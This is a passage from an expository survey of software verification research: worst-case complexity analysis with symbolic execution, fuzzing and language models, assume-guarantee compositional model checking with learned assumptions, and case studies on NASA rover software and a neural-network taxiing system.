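A policy from one small input size may be wrong for larger ones. Luckow and colleagues proved that merging the policies from a range of sizes solves this problem if the range extends far enough. A merged policy allows every choice that any of its parts allows, so adding another size never removes a choice. For a fixed length of history, there are only finitely many choices to add, so the policy must eventually stop growing. From then on, it allows the worst-case path for every size from the start of the range upwards.

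However, the proof does not show where that point is, and it may lie beyond the sizes that SPF can explore fully. The worst case can also be irregular. Another program from the DARPA project, which appears in Păsăreanu's slides, took five minutes to sort a file of 6,000 different words but only a few seconds for 6,001, because the slowdown occurred only when the number of words was a multiple of three. A policy learned only from other sizes could easily miss the slowdown.

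In their experiments, the researchers learned each policy from a single input size, so the proof did not apply. They report that the growth rates were still correct for all their examples. For Merge Sort, a standard sorting method, the policies from sizes 7 and 8 prescribed opposite patterns of choices. Either policy alone reduced the search at size 30 to one path and led to the correct growth rate, whereas the merged policy left 923 paths.

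Even without the guarantee, each result is a lower bound on the worst case, since the solver supplies an input that reaches it. Showing that no input is worse requires a separate proof.

### Combining SPF with fuzzing

SPF-WCA still has to explore every path at small input sizes. *Badger* (Noller, Kersten and Păsăreanu, 2018) starts from concrete inputs instead. It runs SPF alongside a fuzzer, which randomly changes inputs and keeps those that reach new code or use more resources than any earlier input. SPF reconstructs the paths these inputs take, picks a promising point to branch off, and solves for an input that takes the new branch. The fuzzer then continues from that input.

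On Insertion Sort with 64 numbers, Badger took 61 minutes to match what the fuzzer alone achieved in 219. It also generated a two-by-two-pixel image that made an image-processing program do 40 times as much work as the initial input did. The fuzzer alone did slightly better on Quicksort and a hash table. Noller and colleagues acknowledge that Badger had an advantage in these tests because it ran two processes at once and the fuzzer ran only one.

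### Predicting worst cases with language models

By 2024, Păsăreanu was asking whether a language model could predict the constraints for larger inputs from those that SPF-WCA produces for small ones. Her poster, *Complexity Estimation w/ Sym Exe and LLMs*, describes this as useful for generating worst-case inputs of realistic size. For one version of Quicksort with three numbers, for example, the constraints require the numbers to be in ascending order already, and a person would guess that the same is true for 30 numbers.

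In *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (2025), Koh, Noller and colleagues trained a model called WARP to make such predictions. They started from Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a reward. A constraint solver, Z3, checked whether any input satisfied only one of the two formulas, the model's or SPF-WCA's. If none did, the formulas were equivalent and the model received 90% of the possible reward. The other 10% was for using the right format.

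The test had 671 items from 20 Java programs, with input sizes of up to 30. WARP answered 41.1% correctly, compared with 9.8% for the standard instruction-following version of the same model. Training helped, but larger models did better without it. Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.9%, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 88.4%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

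Some items may also be easier than the task suggests. In the sample that Koh and colleagues print, the constraints for sizes 7, 10, 12 and 13 are identical, and the model must give those for size 14, so it could probably answer by copying. But the test may also reject some good answers. Several paths can tie for the worst case, and a model that described a different one from SPF-WCA would get no credit.

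A more practical problem is that the constraints grow with the input, and WARP could output at most about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Koh and colleagues were therefore also trying a version in which the model writes a short Python program that prints the constraints for any input size. In early results, GPT-4 scored more than 90% this way, while the newer GPT-4o had scored 35.8% when writing the constraints directly.

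*ShadowProbe* (2026) uses a similar idea without constraints. A language model writes several programs that each generate inputs of a requested size. ShadowProbe runs the code under test on these inputs and keeps the generator whose inputs make resource use grow fastest. Unlike WARP's solver check, this does not require a correct answer from SPF-WCA, so it can also work at input sizes that symbolic execution cannot reach. But it can only compare the generators the model wrote, which may all miss a worse input.

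## Verifying a system one component at a time

Model checking has a problem similar to path explosion, because when components run at the same time, a model checker has to consider every combination of their states. Two components with 100 states each can have 10,000 combinations, and five can have 10 billion. Compositional verification avoids most of these combinations by checking components separately.

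But a component rarely works correctly in every setting. One that reads a file, for example, may need another component to open the file first. Assume-guarantee reasoning therefore proves a property of one component under an assumption about the rest, then proves that the rest meets the assumption.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Let M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> be two components, P the property and A the assumption. The formula ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The simplest rule has two premises:

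1. ⟨A⟩ M<sub>1</sub> ⟨P⟩: M<sub>1</sub> satisfies P under assumption A.
2. ⟨true⟩ M<sub>2</sub> ⟨A⟩: M<sub>2</sub> satisfies A without any assumption.

If both hold, then ⟨true⟩ M<sub>1</sub> ‖ M<sub>2</sub> ⟨P⟩, which means that M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> running together satisfy P.

Finding A is the hard part. It has to exclude everything that would make M<sub>1</sub> violate P, but still allow everything M<sub>2</sub> does. It should also be much simpler than M<sub>2</sub>. M<sub>2</sub> itself would be a valid assumption, but checking premise 1 would then mean checking the whole system. According to Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu's *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (2003), the rule had limited practical use because people wrote assumptions by hand. Their method computes the assumption automatically.

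### Learning an assumption from counterexamples

The method uses L*, a learning algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* builds an automaton, a set of states connected by actions, that accepts exactly the sequences of actions in an unknown set. It requires a way to check whether a particular sequence belongs to the set and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, L* also needs a sequence that the automaton wrongly accepts or rejects.

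Here the unknown set is the weakest assumption, which contains every sequence of actions by the rest of the system that cannot lead M<sub>1</sub> to violate P. It restricts the rest of the system no more than necessary. The whole system satisfies P if and only if M<sub>2</sub> satisfies this assumption.

A model checker called LTSA supplies the answers:

1. L* tries short sequences, and LTSA checks whether each one could lead M<sub>1</sub> to violate P. L* treats sequences as leading to the same state if it has found no difference in what may follow them. It then proposes an automaton as A.
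2. LTSA checks premise 1. If it fails, A is too weak, and L* uses the counterexample to revise it.
3. If premise 1 holds, LTSA checks premise 2. If that also holds, the system satisfies P.
4. If premise 2 fails, M<sub>2</sub> can perform a sequence that A forbids. LTSA checks what M<sub>1</sub> does in response. If M<sub>1</sub> can violate P, the error is real. If not, A is too strong, and L* revises it.

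Cobleigh and colleagues illustrate this with a communication channel. The Input component receives an input, sends it to the Output component and waits for an acknowledgement. Output produces an output and then acknowledges. The property requires inputs and outputs to alternate, starting with an input. Input is M<sub>1</sub>, so the assumption concerns "send", "output" and "ack", the three actions that Output performs or takes part in.

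L*'s first assumption allows "send" and "ack" in any order but never "output". Premise 1 fails on the sequence "input, send, ack, input", which has two inputs with no output between them, so L* has to exclude "send, ack". Its second assumption has two states. The starting state forbids "output". After a "send", the next action must be "output" or another "send", and either one leads back to the starting state. Premise 1 now holds. Premise 2 also holds, because Output always produces an output before it acknowledges, so the proof is complete.

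If a different version of Output can accept several sends before producing an output, premise 2 fails on "send, send, output", because the second "send" returns A to its starting state, where A forbids "output". But A is too strong, since Input never sends twice without an acknowledgement and this sequence therefore cannot cause a violation. Two proposals later, L* reaches the weakest assumption, which has four states and requires exactly one output between each "send" and the next "ack", and none at other times. It places no restrictions on what follows an action that Input would refuse, such as a second "send" before an "ack", and the new version of Output satisfies it.

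The process always ends because each proposal has more states than the one before, and none has more than the weakest assumption. If the weakest assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals before reaching it. Premise 1 then holds by definition, and any failure of premise 2 is a real error. The process often ends sooner, as it did with the original Output.

This proof applies to components with finitely many states and to safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. It does not cover requirements that something good eventually happens.

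### The K9 rover

Cobleigh and colleagues tried the method on a design model of the K9 rover's executive, the software that carries out the rover's plans. They checked its main component, called the Executive, and another that monitors conditions such as the rover's state. The two share a variable. After the Executive reads it, the monitor must not read it until the Executive clears it.

L* needed four proposals, the last with five states, and the method found a real violation. Its largest check explored 464 states and 2,500 transitions, compared with 3,630 states and 34,653 transitions for checking both components together. But the method took 8.6 seconds, while checking the components together took 0.5.

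In *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions*, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh explain the error and apply the assumption to the program itself. The weakest assumption had six states and required the Executive, after acquiring a lock and reading the variable, to hold the lock until it cleared the variable. But when the variable referred to an irrelevant condition, the Executive began to wait, which released the lock too early. The fix was to clear the variable before checking whether the condition was relevant.

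The Executive had 25,000 lines of C++, and the researchers used JPF to analyse a Java translation of about 7,200 lines. When checking the monitor, JPF abandoned any path that broke the assumption and reported an error if a remaining path violated the property. After the fix, JPF found that the two components together satisfied the property, but premise 1 failed. The design model had also assumed that the Executive always held the lock when it used the variable. Premise 1 held once the researchers added this second assumption, and the Executive satisfied both assumptions.

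Splitting the system saved memory only when there was no error to find. Checking the corrected components together took 953 megabytes of memory and more than 12 minutes. The most demanding separate check took 256 or 316 megabytes, depending on how the researchers encoded the second assumption, and 5 to 7 minutes. In the faulty version, JPF found the error in the combined components in 10 seconds with 23 megabytes, because it could stop at the first violation.

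The test was also small, with only two threads and a single-step plan, because the researchers needed a result from the combined system for comparison and JPF ran out of memory on anything larger. They also had to write code to stand in for the missing component and mark by hand the events the assumption referred to.

### Does splitting a system save memory?

A broader study by Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke in 2006 was less encouraging. They tested the approach on a set of systems and properties, using the verifiers LTSA and FLAVERS. They tried every way of dividing each system into two parts, then made the systems larger by adding more copies of repeated components, such as customers at a gas station. Assume-guarantee reasoning could handle a larger system than ordinary model checking in only a few cases, and then only one that was "a few sizes larger". They concluded that this "raises doubts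 about the usefulness" of the approach. The journal version, *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), reports the same finding. Because the researchers tried every two-part division, they could not have missed a better one, and a developer who had to guess would probably do worse.

In *Refining Interface Alphabets for Compositional Verification*, Gheorghiu, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu describe the 2006 study more favourably. They write that learning did better than whole-system checking on most of the properties tested for two of the systems, the gas station and a graphical interface called Chiron. Both accounts could be right, since a method can use less memory at a given size and still not handle much larger systems.

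In their own 2007 paper, they try to make the assumptions smaller by leaving out irrelevant actions. The idea came from a case study in *Towards a Compositional SPIN*, where Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou had chosen the relevant actions by hand. In one example, a server must prevent two clients from using a shared resource at the same time. Each client can request the resource and cancel its reservation, and the server can grant or deny a request. The learned assumption has eight states when it includes all eight actions (four per client), but only three when it includes just the grants and cancellations.

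A proof is valid even if the assumption leaves out some actions, but leaving out too many can cause false alarms. Suppose the server grants the resource to client 2, client 2 cancels, and the server then grants it to client 1. If the assumption omits client 2's cancellation, both clients appear to hold the resource at once. The refinement method starts with the actions that the property mentions, so it rechecks any apparent violation with the full set. If the violation disappears, the method compares the two sequences, adds an action that appears in only one of them and starts learning again.

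The table shows the results for a model of flight software from NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, in which several users compete for resources. The property was that the rover must not drive and communicate at the same time.

| Users | Largest assumption | Memory, learning | Memory, whole system | Time, learning | Time, whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 states | 1.9 MB | 1.0 MB | 1.9 s | 0.02 s |
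| 3 | 8 states | 3.1 MB | 4.2 MB | 3.6 s | 0.1 s |
| 4 | 10 states | 9.6 MB | 14.3 MB | 9.6 s | 1.5 s |
| 5 | 12 states | 19.0 MB | 143.1 MB | 23.6 s | 27.8 s |
| 6 | 14 states | 47.6 MB | over 1 GB | 93.8 s | did not finish |

Refinement clearly improved learning. Without it, the assumption for three users grew to 440 states, and the run exceeded its 30-minute limit. The table may overstate the savings for five users, because *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) gives the whole-system memory as 14.2 megabytes. That is probably a misprint, since it is slightly less than the figure for four users.

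The reply only partly answers the criticism. Gheorghiu and colleagues deliberately chose properties that had been difficult for learning, but learning could handle a larger system than whole-system checking in only one of their four test cases, the rover model. On one Chiron property, learning took more than an hour with four or five artists (the components that draw the display), while whole-system checking took less than two seconds. The 2008 paper reduced the learning time for five artists to 58 seconds with a rule that uses a separate learned assumption for every component, but whole-system checking was still faster and used less memory.

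### A neural network that guides an aircraft

Saving memory matters less when a component is too complex to check at all. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer neural network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

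Păsăreanu and colleagues model the controller and the aircraft's motion as M<sub>1</sub>. They leave out the camera and the network, M<sub>2</sub>, and work out which estimates of position and heading would keep the aircraft safe. The simplest model divides each of these into left, centre and right, which gives nine possible estimates.

The researchers first confirmed that M<sub>1</sub> was safe if every estimate was correct. They then allowed any estimate at any time and found the sequences that could lead to an unsafe state. They used an earlier algorithm that computes the weakest assumption directly, so they did not need L*.

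The network can make some mistakes and still satisfy the assumption. If the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, the controller must turn left. It does so whether the network outputs the correct position and heading, "centre, pointing right", or "right of centre, pointing straight", so all three estimates are acceptable. The researchers suggest using requirements like this to train and test networks, but leave that to future work.

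During taxiing, the system may not know the aircraft's true position, so the researchers also derived an assumption about the estimates alone. This assumption is stricter because it has to exclude any sequence of estimates that could be unsafe for some true position. In the simplest model, it had 7 states, compared with 99 for M<sub>1</sub>. With 101 divisions for position instead of three, it had 301 states, compared with 92,709 for M<sub>1</sub>, and took 82 seconds to compute.

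Păsăreanu and colleagues did not prove premise 2, that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. They considered this infeasible because the network is large and because the camera and conditions such as changing light are hard to model. Instead, they proposed a monitor that checks each estimate during taxiing and aborts if the sequence breaks the assumption. PRISM, a model checker that also calculates probabilities, confirmed that the modelled system with this monitor never violated either safety requirement.

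To find out how often the monitor would abort, the researchers measured the network's errors on 11,108 images. One version of the network estimated position correctly 60% of the time when the aircraft was right of centre, and heading correctly 52% of the time when it was pointing right. If these errors are independent, as the model assumes, an aircraft that is both right of centre and pointing right gets an acceptable estimate about 74% of the time and a fully correct one only 31% of the time. The probability of an abort approached 100% over longer runs for both versions tested, though more slowly for the more accurate one.

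The safety guarantee also depends on the model of the controller and the aircraft. The modeled aircraft moves between zones in discrete steps, whereas a real aircraft moves continuously. The model ends when the monitor aborts, so the researchers did not prove that the aircraft would then stop safely.
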